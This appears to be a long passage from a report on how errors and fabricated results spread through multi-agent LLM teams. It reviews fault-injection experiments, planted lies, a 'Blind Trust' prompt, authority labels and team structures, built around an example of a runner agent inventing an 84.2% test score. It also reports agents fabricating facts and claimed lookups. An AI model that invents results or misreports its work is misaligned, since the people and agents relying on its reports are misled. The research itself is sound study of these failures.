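Singh and Pawar tracked particular numbers, while the 500-chain experiment averaged over all the claims in an answer. An average can fall while the most important error remains. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, four of them false, and the score is the share of claims that are false, 0.40. If the next agent deletes two trivial false claims and keeps the one that the conclusion depends on, two of the remaining eight claims are false and the score drops to 0.25. Adding six true claims to the original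 answer and correcting nothing would also lower the score to 0.25.

Deletion can't account for the whole fall, because corrections were about three times as common. The agents could make those corrections partly because their training data covered the topics. A model trained on thousands of pages about DNA can detect a false statement about DNA, but training can't supply the correct figure from a company filing that the model hasn't seen, or the score of a test that nobody ran. The agents in the 500 chains also had the original question and all the earlier answers, whereas Singh and Pawar's agents received only the latest text.

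The results are therefore compatible. Later agents are likely to help with errors they can recognise from general knowledge, but they have nothing to compare the runner's 84.2% with, so the financial chain is the closer model for a fabricated measurement.

Some altered values also disappeared from the financial chain without a gate. In the version without checks, 92.2% of the altered values were still in the text after the analyst, 65.9% after the writer and 60.7% after the reviewer. Most of the loss came at the writer's step, probably because a short report has no room for every figure. Some of these errors may have remained in another form, because the test searched only for the altered value. A report that left out the $71.2 billion but kept the 8.3% increase could pass as clean.

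### Distortion and lost doubt

Agents can distort a claim even when they only have to repeat it. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes experiments modelled on the children's game, mostly chains of translations in which each output became the next input. Longer chains distorted the content more, and adding languages or models often made the distortion worse. No agent in these chains was asked to improve the text, which may be why the content deteriorated while the general-knowledge answers improved on one measure.

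Doubt about a result is especially easy to lose. *Lost in Communication* uses the term "vanishing uncertainty" for doubt that weakens between the agent that has it and the agent that acts on the result. The paper tests for this where an orchestrator relays a subagent's reply. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the loss to the format of the hand-off. An agent may have considered several answers, but its message contains only the one it chose, so a guess can be worded exactly like a near-certain answer.

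In the matplotlib run that Cemri and colleagues published, an agent called its test output an example, and the planner ignored the label. The runner's sentence has no such label. Even if the runner had written "probably around 84%", the analyst's subtraction would have turned this into a gain of about six points, and the writer might well have dropped the "about".

### A model that allows errors to grow or shrink

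A formula built from escape chances can only give a lower value as the chain gets longer. It can't represent an agent that makes an error worse or one that partly corrects it. Yu, Lu and colleagues propose a more flexible model, REPA, in *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026).

They run the same question twice, once normally and once with an error added, and have a language model rate how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. The ratings go from 0 to 1 and cover four kinds of problem, including factual errors and hallucination. For each agent v, REPA then estimates two tables of numbers, or matrices:

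change in input = Aᵥ × changes arriving from the source and from earlier agents

change in output = Mᵥ × change in input

Aᵥ describes how upstream changes combine in what the agent reads, and Mᵥ describes how the agent responds. In a chain with only one kind of error, each matrix is a single number, and the predicted change at the end is again a product. Here the factors scale the size of the change and don't measure the chance of escape, so a factor of 0.5 halves the error and 1.5 increases it by half. With several kinds of error, the matrices can also represent one kind turning into another.

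To test the model, Yu and colleagues measured each agent's responses on one set of questions and used them to predict the effect on the final answers to another set. Across three base models, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.84, where 1 would mean that REPA put all the test conditions in the right order. A simpler method that predicted the final error directly from the initial one averaged 0.47. REPA was much less good at predicting the size of the effects, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on the same scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for the simpler method. A developer could use REPA to decide which arrangement is more fragile, but not to estimate how much damage an invented score would do.

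Yu and colleagues also found that the effect of false information depended heavily on who received it. A factual error in one agent's input lowered the accuracy of the final answer by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while the same error in the shared input lowered it by 16 to 27 points. When only one agent had the error, the others could still work from a correct copy. Only one agent made up the runner's score, but no correct copy of it exists, so its effect is probably closer to that of an error in the shared input.

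### When a bad input changes the plan

REPA and the survival formula both treat the agents' sequence of steps as given. But an agent that reads something odd may call another tool, ask a different agent or stop early, so an error can change that sequence as well as the answer.

Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for such changes on 32 tasks from GAIA, a set of practical questions for AI assistants. Each task had attached files. A coordinator chose which specialist agent to use next, and the agents shared a workspace. Mazhar and colleagues damaged the information after a tool had extracted it from a file, for example by swapping table columns, changing units but not their labels, or adding misread characters like those scanning produces. They compared 614 damaged runs with clean runs of the same task.

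They reduced each trace in a pair to a list of actions, such as which agent the coordinator chose and whether a tool call succeeded, and ignored the wording. Then they counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other, and divided by the length of the longer list. A result of 0 means both runs followed the same steps. Repeated clean runs of 20 tasks differed by only 0.05 on average, so the damage probably caused most of the large differences.

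| Did the steps change? | Did the answer change? | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 15.3% |
| Yes | No | 40.3% |
| Yes | Yes | 39.9% |
| No | No | 4.5% |

In one run from the first row, a watermark on an image led the team to leave some fractions out of a list, even though the team used the same agents and tools in the same order as in the clean run. In a run from the second row, stray symbols in a spreadsheet's number cells increased the work from three steps to nine, but the team reached the same answer as in the clean run. Mazhar and colleagues call the second outcome recovery, but this means only that the answer matched the clean run's answer, which may have been wrong.

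When the steps changed, the coordinator usually chose different agents or tools (80.6% of these runs). Some runs went on longer than the clean version (37.4%) and some stopped early (25.3%), and a single run could show more than one of these changes. Runs with silent errors had the same median token use as the clean run. Unusual activity or high token use is therefore a poor indicator of a wrong result, at least in this system. The exact shares depend on the setup, as Mazhar and colleagues acknowledge, and a fixed chain gives agents far fewer ways to change the steps.

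These errors came from damaged files, and some were easy to notice, such as symbols in a number column, so the team could react to them. A fabricated result is usually well formed because a language model wrote it to fit the request, so it probably causes a silent error more often than the damaged files did. If the runner had reported 184.2% accuracy, the analyst might have sent the work back.

A well-formed fabrication can still change later steps of the plan. If the team in the running example had planned to try a third method if the second failed, the agents would skip it because the false success gave them no reason to change course. The trace would look efficient.

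### Errors that nobody planted

Experiments with planted errors can't show whether the errors agents make on their own spread the same way. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026; not the group that developed DCFA) traced naturally occurring errors through 95 failed runs, mostly from the Who&When collection. In 25 of the runs, the failure began with a fabrication, which could be an invented fact, a claimed lookup that never took place, or a placeholder, such as a made-up file path, that an agent passed to a tool.

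The typical error went through five recorded links between its origin and the visible failure. Often, one agent formed a false belief and sent it in a message to another, which acted on it. Fabrications surfaced a median of five steps after they began, compared with 8.5 for observations that an agent had misread or dropped. The numbers are small, but agents seem to accept an invented fact quickly and report it as part of the answer.

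In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs. Some agents tried to recover for other reasons, often because they noticed the team was repeating itself, but no attempt fully removed the false information. Typically an agent made a new plan but kept the belief that had spoiled the old one, so the same problem returned in a different form.

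An AI model, Claude, did all the annotation for this study, without a comparison against several human annotators. The sample also includes only failed runs, so it leaves out errors that agents fixed in time. It is therefore of little use for estimating how often recovery works, but it does include examples of agents keeping a false belief after changing their plans.

### The runner's score after each hand-off

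In the running example, the runner's sentence is the easiest version to check because it gives the score, 84.2%. The analyst's version gives a gain of 6.1 points, so a checker has to know that the baseline was 78.1% and add the gain to it before looking for the source of the score. If the analyst passes on only the gain, a program that searches for 84.2% won't find it.

"Clearly better" is even harder to check because it contains no number. A reader could assume it is based on several tests or only one. A reviewer can still ask for the evidence, but first has to work out which result the claim is based on.

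Suppose someone notices the missing test a week later and deletes the runner's sentence. The 6.1 is still in the analyst's file and "clearly better" is still in the final document, and neither mentions the runner. To correct the record, the team has to find and re-examine every statement and decision that relied on the score, including any decision to skip further tests because the method already looked better.

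## Why agents believe reports from other agents

The analyst in the running example could have stopped the 84.2% figure from spreading by asking for the test program's output, but it subtracted the baseline without checking. Researchers can't directly observe whether a language model believes a claim, so they measure whether it acts on the claim, for example by copying an answer or taking the route that another agent recommends. By this measure, agents often believe each other, sometimes despite contrary evidence they have just read, but the rate varies widely with the model and the setting.

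### What the receiver has to go on

An agent that receives a report has little to judge it by, because it doesn't see the sender's trace and the report may arrive in the same form as a program's output.

Training may also make agents trusting, but this is still a conjecture. Anthropic suggests that agents have few defences against deceptive sources because most applications only test whether an agent fulfils a user's request, and learning who is trustworthy takes accumulated experience. Testing this would require training two otherwise identical models, one of them among unreliable agents. Anthropic's experiments compare finished models, which differ in many ways.

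Accepting a report is also often sensible. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a hand-off in which one model drafts an answer and a second gives the final one. Without the draft or any evidence of its own, the second model could barely answer. The analyst is in a similar position, since it has no other source for the new method's score.

### Wrong reports against good evidence

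In other runs, Gong and colleagues gave the second model everything it needed to answer alone, such as the relevant passages or a description of the database. They tested five models in this role on five sets of tasks, with and without the draft.

Across the five models, the receivers could solve 2,667 items on their own. When given the draft, they got 297 of these wrong (11.1%), and the rate reached 32% for the worst combination of model and task. In 77 of the 82 cases that Gong and colleagues checked, the receiver had switched to the draft's wrong answer.

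One question was which of two film directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, is from the United States. According to the passages, Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut. The receiver, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote that its teammate had "oddly" picked Wang despite these facts, but then answered Wang too, "for consistency". This was typical of the two models that wrote out their reasoning in full, which cited the relevant evidence in nearly all of their 60 overridden answers and still followed the draft.

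Gong and colleagues took correct drafts and changed only the final answer and at most one sentence stating it. On a set of questions that require several linked facts, this turned 12 of GPT-4o-mini's 48 right answers into wrong ones. On database queries, the same kind of edit affected only one of 113 answers across three models, perhaps because a database description leaves less room for interpretation.

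### Reports that arrive as tool results

*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested whether the channel a claim arrives through makes it more persuasive. Claude Opus 5 had to give the colour code assigned to an item, or abstain if it lacked a sufficient basis for an answer. In most conversations, one message stated a wrong code, and nothing else supported or contradicted it.

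| Where the wrong code appeared | How often the model gave it |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 |
| In the assistant's own earlier statement | 0 of 22, then 0 of 24 in a repeat |
| In a tool result | 14 of 24, then 7 of 24 in a repeat |
| In a tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 |
| In a tool result that the user had announced | 57 of 60 |
| In plain text that the user had announced | 60 of 60 |

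A record's influence probably depended more on whether the task presented it as material to use than on whether it arrived as a tool result. Tool results had an advantage in the upper rows, but plain text worked at least as well in the last two, where the user announced both records in advance and told the model to inspect them. A hand-off usually presents upstream output as material to use, because the downstream agent's instructions tell it to work from that output.

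Bronder warns against calling this gullibility. The model had no sign that the code was wrong, so it may have read the task competently when it gave the code. In a separate run, the model also had a tool that checked the code against a reliable source. It used the tool in all 144 conversations and never gave a wrong code. Checking was effortless there and a natural step in the conversation, so the result may not hold where a check takes an hour. Still, the result suggests that Opus 5 accepted the other records partly because it had no way to check them.

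### The Blind Trust experiment

A widely repeated result seems to show that better models are easier to fool. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, injected 15 kinds of fault into three agent systems, each of which ran on either GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3. They measured robustness as

robustness = tasks solved despite the fault / tasks solved without any fault

Table-Critic is a system that answers questions about tables. A generator writes an answer with its reasoning, a judge checks it, and a refiner corrects it if the judge finds a mistake. To create a fault they call Blind Trust, Jia and colleagues instructed the judge to trust the generator unconditionally, then put errors into the generator's reasoning.

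GPT-5's robustness was 6.3% (about 22 of 348 tasks), while DeepSeek-V3, the weaker model, scored 70.6% (about 221 of 313). The whole gap comes from Table-Critic, because robustness was 0% in the other two systems, MetaGPT and Camel.

Jia and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-5's stricter obedience. They report that the judge accepted the faulty reasoning in about 93.68% of GPT-5's failures, but that figure equals the overall failure rate (100% minus 6.32%), so it may not be a separate count. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, gives the popular reading that a model better at following instructions is also better at following bad ones.

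This is a fair conclusion about how the models follow instructions, but it is weak evidence about their credulity, because the judge's prompt told it to accept the generator's work. GPT-5 obeyed, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the order and corrected the answer. To find out which model is more credulous, researchers have to give both models false content without ordering them to believe it.

The Hallucination fault in the same study comes close to that. Jia and colleagues replaced facts in an agent's output with plausible false ones, removed words of doubt or added invented reasoning steps. In MetaGPT, GPT-5, the stronger model, resisted this better than DeepSeek-V3 (45.3% against 23.3%). DeepSeek-V3 again scored higher when the researchers gave agents in Table-Critic conflicting roles (91.1% against 79.3%), which also works by corrupting an agent's prompt. These results fit obedience to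 altered prompts better than a general readiness to believe other agents.

The comparison is confounded because MetaGPT writes code and lets agents look up earlier messages, which gave GPT-5 something to check the false content against. A better test would put the same errors into Table-Critic with and without the order to trust. One pair of models is also weak evidence for a general claim about model strength.

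The result still matters because developers may write such an order without noticing. A prompt that tells the analyst "the runner has tested the method, so use its results" is a mild version of Blind Trust, and a very obedient model may be less likely to question it.

### One liar among four scouts

In Anthropic's scout experiment from August 2026, a listener makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it can't observe. Four scripted scouts each report on part of that world, and one of them lies at a fixed rate about facts that affect the decision. Nobody tells the listener to trust the scouts, and nobody warns it that a source may be unreliable. But the scouts' reports overlap, so a lie eventually contradicts an honest report.

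Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, even when they contradict each other. "Learn who lies" drops the liar's reports as soon as contradictions with two other scouts identify the liar. A listener that does no better than "trust everyone" has gained nothing from the contradictions.

As the liar lied more often, routing accuracy stayed near 0.85 for Claude Mythos 5 and fell to 0.62 for the Sonnet models. Newer models recovered more of the gap between the two policies, and the models ranked the same in four different scenarios. These figures measure correct decisions, so 0.85 doesn't mean Mythos 5 detected 85% of the lies. All the models come from one company, but the trend matches the Hallucination result in MetaGPT, where stronger models were harder to mislead when they weren't instructed to trust.

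### When the lone voice is right

Anthropic also ran a hidden-profile experiment, in which a group can find the right answer only if its members share what each of them alone knows. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent each were decisive for the right one.

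Across 400 episodes per model, a majority of the agents in a Mythos 5 group chose the right option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single coin toss per group would have been right half the time, so the shared facts misled most groups. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time, which shows that the models could weigh the evidence once they had it.

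Distrust explains only some of the low scores. An agent may never mention its decisive fact, or may mention it but give way when the others disagree. The group may also hear the fact and ignore it. The voting results don't show which of these happened, so they are weaker evidence about trust than the scout results.

### Why a general rise in scepticism would backfire

Making every agent more suspicious of claims that only one colleague supports would help listeners in the scout experiment, where the false report is usually the one that the others contradict, but it would hurt groups in the hidden-profile experiment, where the lone report contains the fact that should decide the matter. Making agents more receptive to lone reports would have the opposite effects.

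When most reports are true, a receiver that rejects some at random will usually discard more true reports than false ones. If 90 of 100 reports are true and the receiver rejects 30 of the 100 at random, it blocks three false reports and loses 27 true ones, on average. Scepticism helps only if the receiver can tell which reports are more likely to be false.

Gong and colleagues measured the same trade-off on three of their task sets. Removing the draft raised accuracy by 1.7 to 10.9 points when the draft was wrong and lowered it by 20.7 to 25.4 points when the draft was right. Bronder's "unchecked" mark, which was added along with other fields, also seems to have discouraged the model from using correct records. With these additions, the model used a correct code in 3 of 12 cases, down from 11 of 12, while its use of wrong codes hardly changed. The samples are small, but the vague warning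 gave the model no way to tell good records from bad ones.

Anthropic points out that human trust is conditional. For example, a court may discount a witness who stands to gain from a verdict and still protect a lone witness. Agents rarely have the information they need to make these distinctions, such as another agent's past accuracy or its reasons for making a claim.

### Who supposedly made the claim

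Researchers can test the effect of a source by attributing the same claim to different sources. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions along with answers that supposedly came from friends, human experts or other language models. For each question, the supposed respondents all gave the same answer, which was wrong about half the time.

With nine respondents, the models followed wrong answers from "experts" more than twice as often as wrong answers from "other LLMs" on reading comprehension (36.5% against 16.0%) and on questions that need several steps of reasoning (39.0% against 15.5%). On moral judgments, the figures were 63.9% and 38.7%. "Friends" had about the same influence as "other LLMs".

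Wrong answers from other LLMs had a smaller effect than the figures alone suggest. The models got 10% to 12% of the reading comprehension questions wrong without any outside answer, so nine wrong LLMs added only about five points to the error rate. But those LLMs gave only their answers, while an agent's report usually includes an explanation, which may be more persuasive. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) measured the influence of a peer's reasoning separately from that of its stated answer. For Qwen3.5-9B, the reasoning accounted for 69% of their combined influence.

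Gong and colleagues found no detectable effect from more ordinary labels. They presented the same wrong draft labeled as a teammate's work, labeled as the output of an "unverified tool", or without any source. GPT-4o-mini lost 26.6%, 25.0% and 28.1% of its right answers respectively, compared with 1.6% when it saw no draft. It still lost 25.0% when told that the evidence took precedence over the teammate's draft. These results are consistent with Bajaj and Tiganj's, since none of these labels presents the source as an expert. Calling a tool unverified may be too weak a warning to outweigh a detailed draft.

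A stated record of accuracy has a stronger effect. Batra and colleagues described a disagreeing peer either as a professor or as an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record. They measured how far the receiver leaned towards the peer's answer Y over its own earlier answer X:

m = log p(Y) − log p(X)

The table converts the average changes in m into factors. A factor of 2 means that the probability of one answer relative to the other doubled.

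| Change in the label | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a poor to a strong track record | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| From ordinary person to professor | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| From another agent's text to the receiver's own | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

A professor with a poor track record persuaded all three models less than a peer with no description did. The models therefore responded to evidence of reliability when the prompt included it, but most hand-offs don't include any. The track records were invented, so a false record would presumably have worked as well as a true one.

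In the last row, models gave the same text more weight when it was labeled as their own. Bronder's model, by contrast, never adopted a code from its own earlier statement. The two tasks were very different. Batra and colleagues showed the receiver a full response with reasoning, while Bronder's assistant only asserted a code, in a conversation that told the model to retrieve a record. Agents that reread their own notes could behave like the models in either study.

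Authority labels can also weaken a model's confidence in a right answer. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), confidence fell about twice as far when five labeled peers backed a wrong answer as when only one did.

### How confident the report sounds

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, gave eight small open models the same estimate from a peer in neutral, assertive or hesitant wording. The models had already estimated how likely a statement was to be true, and Dhayalkar measured how far they moved:

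weight = (new estimate − old estimate) / (peer's estimate − old estimate)

If a model's estimate starts at 40% and moves to 60% after a peer reports 80%, the weight on the peer's report is 0.5, because the estimate moved half of the way to the peer's figure. A weight of 0 means the estimate didn't change, and a negative weight means it moved away from the peer's figure. Over 73,080 exchanges, the weight depended on the wording as well as the numbers and was sometimes negative. The models had between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may respond differently.

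An agent's confidence seems to be a poor sign that it is right. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, agents' stated confidence rose by 10.5 points when the debate ended in a wrong answer and by only 5.5 points when it ended in a right one. Agents in the failed debates still finished near 90% confidence. The runner's plain "reaches 84.2% accuracy" therefore gives the analyst very little evidence that the test took place.

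### Doubts that don't change the action

Anthropic says that every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that consensus isn't always evidence, but that the models weren't disposed to act on this without a prompt. Other studies find a similar gap between what models say about a source and what they do. *Beyond Belief* (2026) had five models rate false notices for credibility, then gave them tools and a related user request. Models carried out harmful actions even after expressing distrust of the notice.

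Models can also rely more on a source they rate as less trustworthy. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but chose the algorithm more often when the two had equal past performance. Many of these models were old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Claude 3 family. Even so, asking an agent whom it trusts seems a poor way to predict whose report it will use.

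An agent's written reasoning may not reveal why it accepted a report either. Batra and colleagues tested small models, with 8 to 10 billion parameters, by forcing them to answer right after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. Of the answers that the models eventually changed, 48.5% to 65.4% had already changed by that point, compared with 12.6% to 35.4% when models reconsidered a question without seeing their peers' messages. So in many cases, the models had changed their answer before they wrote an explanation for it.

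### From liars to sincere fabrications

Most of these experiments use scripted lies or planted errors. A receiving agent can't see the sender's intention, so findings about how easily agents accept plausible false claims carry over fairly well to fabricated results.

Defences that work against inserted errors may work less well against mistakes that models make themselves. Gong and colleagues asked receivers to reason step by step about drafts that contained either the first model's own mistake or a wrong conclusion inserted by researchers. On one set of questions, reasoning cut the share of right answers lost to inserted errors from 45% to 9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 15% to 1% for Kimi K2.6. It did not reliably reduce the share lost to the first model's own mistakes. For GPT-5.4, that share rose from 15% to 32%, although this could be chance.

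A natural mistake usually comes with reasoning that leads to it, while an inserted conclusion may clash with the text around it. But natural mistakes also cluster on questions that the first model found hard, so the questions may explain the difference. The contrast was weaker on a second set. There, reasoning helped Kimi K2.6 at least as much against natural mistakes (93% to 56%) as against inserted ones (93% to 67%), though each comparison had fewer than 20 items. Not all natural mistakes are fabrications, but the sending model wrote them itself, as it would a fabrication.

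It is even harder to learn which agents to distrust when they fabricate results sincerely. The dishonest scout lied repeatedly, so a listener could learn to ignore it. An agent that invents a result in 2% of its tasks would have a nearly perfect record, and Batra and colleagues' results suggest that a strong record makes the next report more persuasive. The scout experiment also relies on other sources covering the same facts. If the runner were one of the four scouts, no other scout would have run the test, so nothing would contradict the 84.2%.

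## How the structure of a team spreads or contains an error

A fabricated result misleads only the agents it reaches, and those agents are more likely to catch it if they also read something that contradicts it. The team's structure affects which agents the result reaches and what else they read. Researchers have studied this by making one agent faulty and measuring how much worse the whole team does. In the best-known comparison, hierarchies lost the least performance and chains lost the most. Later experiments suggest that the hierarchies did well largely because several of their agents worked on the same thing, and that the harm from an error depends heavily on where in the team it starts.

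### Teams drawn as graphs

A directed graph is a set of points joined by arrows. To represent a team this way, let each point be an agent and draw an arrow from u to v if u reports to v:

G = (V, E), where V is the set of agents and E is the set of arrows

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares three team structures. In a linear team, messages go one way along a chain (A → B → C), as in the running example. In a flat team, every agent exchanges messages with every other. A hierarchical team combines one-way and mutual communication, for example A → (B ↔ C).

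The study formally defines a hierarchy as a tree in which one agent receives no messages and every other agent receives them from exactly one. A plain chain fits this definition, but one of the study's "hierarchical" systems does not, because it has a judge who reads two debaters. The results are therefore better understood as a comparison of six particular systems than of three pure structures.

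### One faulty agent in six systems

| System | Structure | Agents | Tasks | Faulty agent | Final agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | 5 | All four | Code engineer | Test engineer |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 3 | Code only | Coder | Tester |
| Camel | Flat | 2 | All four | Assistant | User (also an agent) |
| SPP | Flat | 2 to 5 | Code only | Programmer | AI assistant |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 3 | All four | Debater | Judge |
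| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 4 | All four | Solver | Critic |

The four tasks were 164 short programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 sentences to translate and 80 pairs of chatbot answers to judge. Each task had a score from 0 to 100. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o.

Huang and colleagues introduced faults in two ways. AutoTransform has a language model rewrite an agent's profile, the text that describes its role, so that the agent still does its job but makes errors that are hard to notice. AutoInject instead alters the agent's messages before the other agents receive them, by default changing a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message. AutoInject controls the number of errors precisely, whereas an agent with a rewritten profile sometimes makes none. The other agents are not told that one of them is faulty.

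On average, the faults lowered scores by 5.5 points in hierarchical systems, 10.5 in flat ones and 23.7 in linear ones. The order was the same for both models and both kinds of fault. The size of the hierarchical drop is uncertain, because the drops listed in the paper's conclusion are 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault, which can't average to 5.5.

Scores fell most in code generation, by 22.6 points, compared with 9.9 for arithmetic, 5.4 for judging answers and 4.7 for translation. The ranking partly reflects how much a single error affects each score, since one wrong line can make a whole program fail its tests, while one poor phrase barely changes a translation score.

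One published example closely resembles a fabricated result. An agent reviewed a function that returned the wrong value and correctly pointed out the bug. It approved the same faulty code when a comment on the line marked the bug as fixed. According to Huang and colleagues, comments like this could mislead all six systems.

### Why an added error sometimes helped

In some cases, the faulty agent improved the result. Altered messages raised MAD's score by up to 12.1% when it judged answers with GPT-3.5. With GPT-4o, the largest gain was 4.2%, on code.

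Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. First, an obvious error can make another agent send the work back, and the repair may fix older mistakes too. In one run, a program for Fibonacci numbers already had a wrong value when AutoInject added another. A second agent noticed only the new error and asked for a correction, and the first agent fixed both. Second, in debates where agents built on the same model keep repeating themselves, a strange claim can interrupt the repetition.

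Both explanations depend on other agents noticing the error. When AutoInject altered 60% of the lines in a message instead of 40%, three of the systems did better at writing code, apparently because the errors were too obvious to miss. A plausible figure like the runner's 84.2% would not have this benefit.

### Challenger and Inspector

Huang and colleagues then added two defences to the weaker structures. Challenger is an instruction in every agent's profile to challenge the results it receives. Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts all messages, checks them and corrects errors. The table gives the percentage of programming problems solved by Self-collaboration, the three-agent chain.

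| Fault | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Rewritten profile | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Altered messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The abstract says the defences recover "up to 96.4%" of the errors that faulty agents make. The figure is really the share of lost performance that both defences together restored in the second row:

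(75.0 − 43.3) / (76.2 − 43.3) = 96.4%

The fault reduced the number of problems solved from 125 to 71 out of 164, and the defences brought it back to 123. When messages were altered, the defences recovered 93.2% of the loss. Challenger alone recovered at least 83% of the loss in both cases, with only a few extra instructions.

These results also weaken the case against chains. Self-collaboration kept the same three roles in the same order, yet lost almost no performance once its agents could object or an inspector could make repairs. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026) argues that many tests of linear teams include no step in which a later agent can correct an error, so researchers mistake the effect of a missing repair step for a weakness of the chain itself. Its own design keeps the chain but adds a checker and an engineer who fixes what the checker finds.

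Errors were easier for the defences to catch than they would be for the reviewer in the running example, because an inspector can read a program and work out whether it solves the problem, while the reviewer has only the score in the runner's report.

### Hierarchy or redundancy?

The comparison between structures was unbalanced. Both hierarchical systems ran on all four tasks, but one linear and one flat system ran only on code, the most fragile task. This probably made the linear and flat averages look worse. The paper's mean drop is about 13.3 points across the three structures but 10.6 across the four tasks, and the two would be the same if every structure had faced every task equally. The imbalance can't easily explain why flat systems beat linear ones, since each group had one code-only system.

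The hierarchical systems also had more than one agent working on the same subtask. Huang and colleagues attribute the result to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of an answer. A judge with two debaters can compare their answers, whereas a tester at the end of a chain sees only one coder's program. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a higher-level agent from that of a second attempt at the subtask.

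Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, come closer to separating them, with newer models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models). They built three teams:

- In the sequential team, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to an agent that makes the final decision.
- The hierarchical team has one supervisor, who assigns the task to one worker and judges the evidence that comes back.
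- The flat team is the sequential one with an extra link that takes the worker's evidence straight to the decision agent.

They then interfered with messages on 100 tasks, including web administration and software repair. Some messages never arrived, while others arrived late, incomplete, out of date or with altered content. Across 15,882 such faults, the flat team succeeded 53.0% of the time and the sequential team 3.3%. The hierarchical team, which had a supervisor and a single worker, succeeded 3.2% of the time.

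The extra link helped almost only when the fault affected the evidence the worker sent to the next agent. It raised success by about 66.5 percentage points when that message was lost, and by about 42 when its content was wrong. When earlier messages were lost, the link changed success by less than one point. The other two teams' very low figures are partly due to strict scoring, which counted some tasks as failures if the required evidence was missing, even when the answer was right.

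This is good evidence that hierarchy alone doesn't protect a team, but the flat team's advantage wouldn't apply to a fabricated result. The extra link helped because it carried a copy of the worker's evidence from before the fault. If the worker had invented the evidence, both links would have carried the same invented evidence. In the running example, a direct link from the runner to the reviewer would only deliver the same 84.2% twice. A second runner that actually ran the test and got, say, 78.9% would give the analyst a reason to question the first figure.

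Zhou and colleagues also found that in the web administration tasks, a worker that lost one observation could sometimes look at the website again. In a set of 110 runs with DeepSeek, 82 received a later table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs that received no later table all failed. Checking the source again would also expose the runner's score, if some agent had a reason to check.

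### Redundancy without comparison

Having several agents do the same work doesn't help if nobody compares the results. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) across 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the tasks ranged from financial analysis to planning in Minecraft. Single agents and teams had the same total computing budget.

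| Structure | What happens to the agents' outputs | Average success | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No hand-off | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | An aggregator joins them without comparing them | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate them with each other | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator checks them, and agents also talk to each other | 45.2% | 5.1 |
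| Centralised | An orchestrator checks them | 46.3% | 4.4 |

The independent agents did clearly worse than a single agent, although their work overlapped about as much as the work in the other teams. Kim and colleagues also found that the three kinds of team that compared outputs made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent teams made 4.6% more. The centralised and decentralised teams were about equally successful, so comparing outputs seems to matter more than whether an orchestrator or the agents do it.

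The best structure also depends on the task. On financial analysis, where agents could study different parts of a company's filings at the same time, centralised teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On the Minecraft tasks, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

### What "17.2 times" measures

The study's best-known result, in the last column of the table, is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean 17.2 times as many wrong answers, because a single agent failed 53.4% of the time, and 17.2 times that would be more than 900%.

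Kim and colleagues define two measures. The task-level one is the simple ratio:

task-level amplification = failure rate of the team / failure rate of a single agent

The reported values are about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table give 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralised ones. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 come from the trace-level measure, which uses the text in the traces to estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause.

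Even with this definition, the 17.2 is hard to interpret. Independent agents don't coordinate, and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures among them. Independent teams also took only 58% more turns than a single agent, while centralised teams took 285% more. Elsewhere, the paper uses the same figure for individual mistakes that reach the final output unchecked, which is a different quantity.

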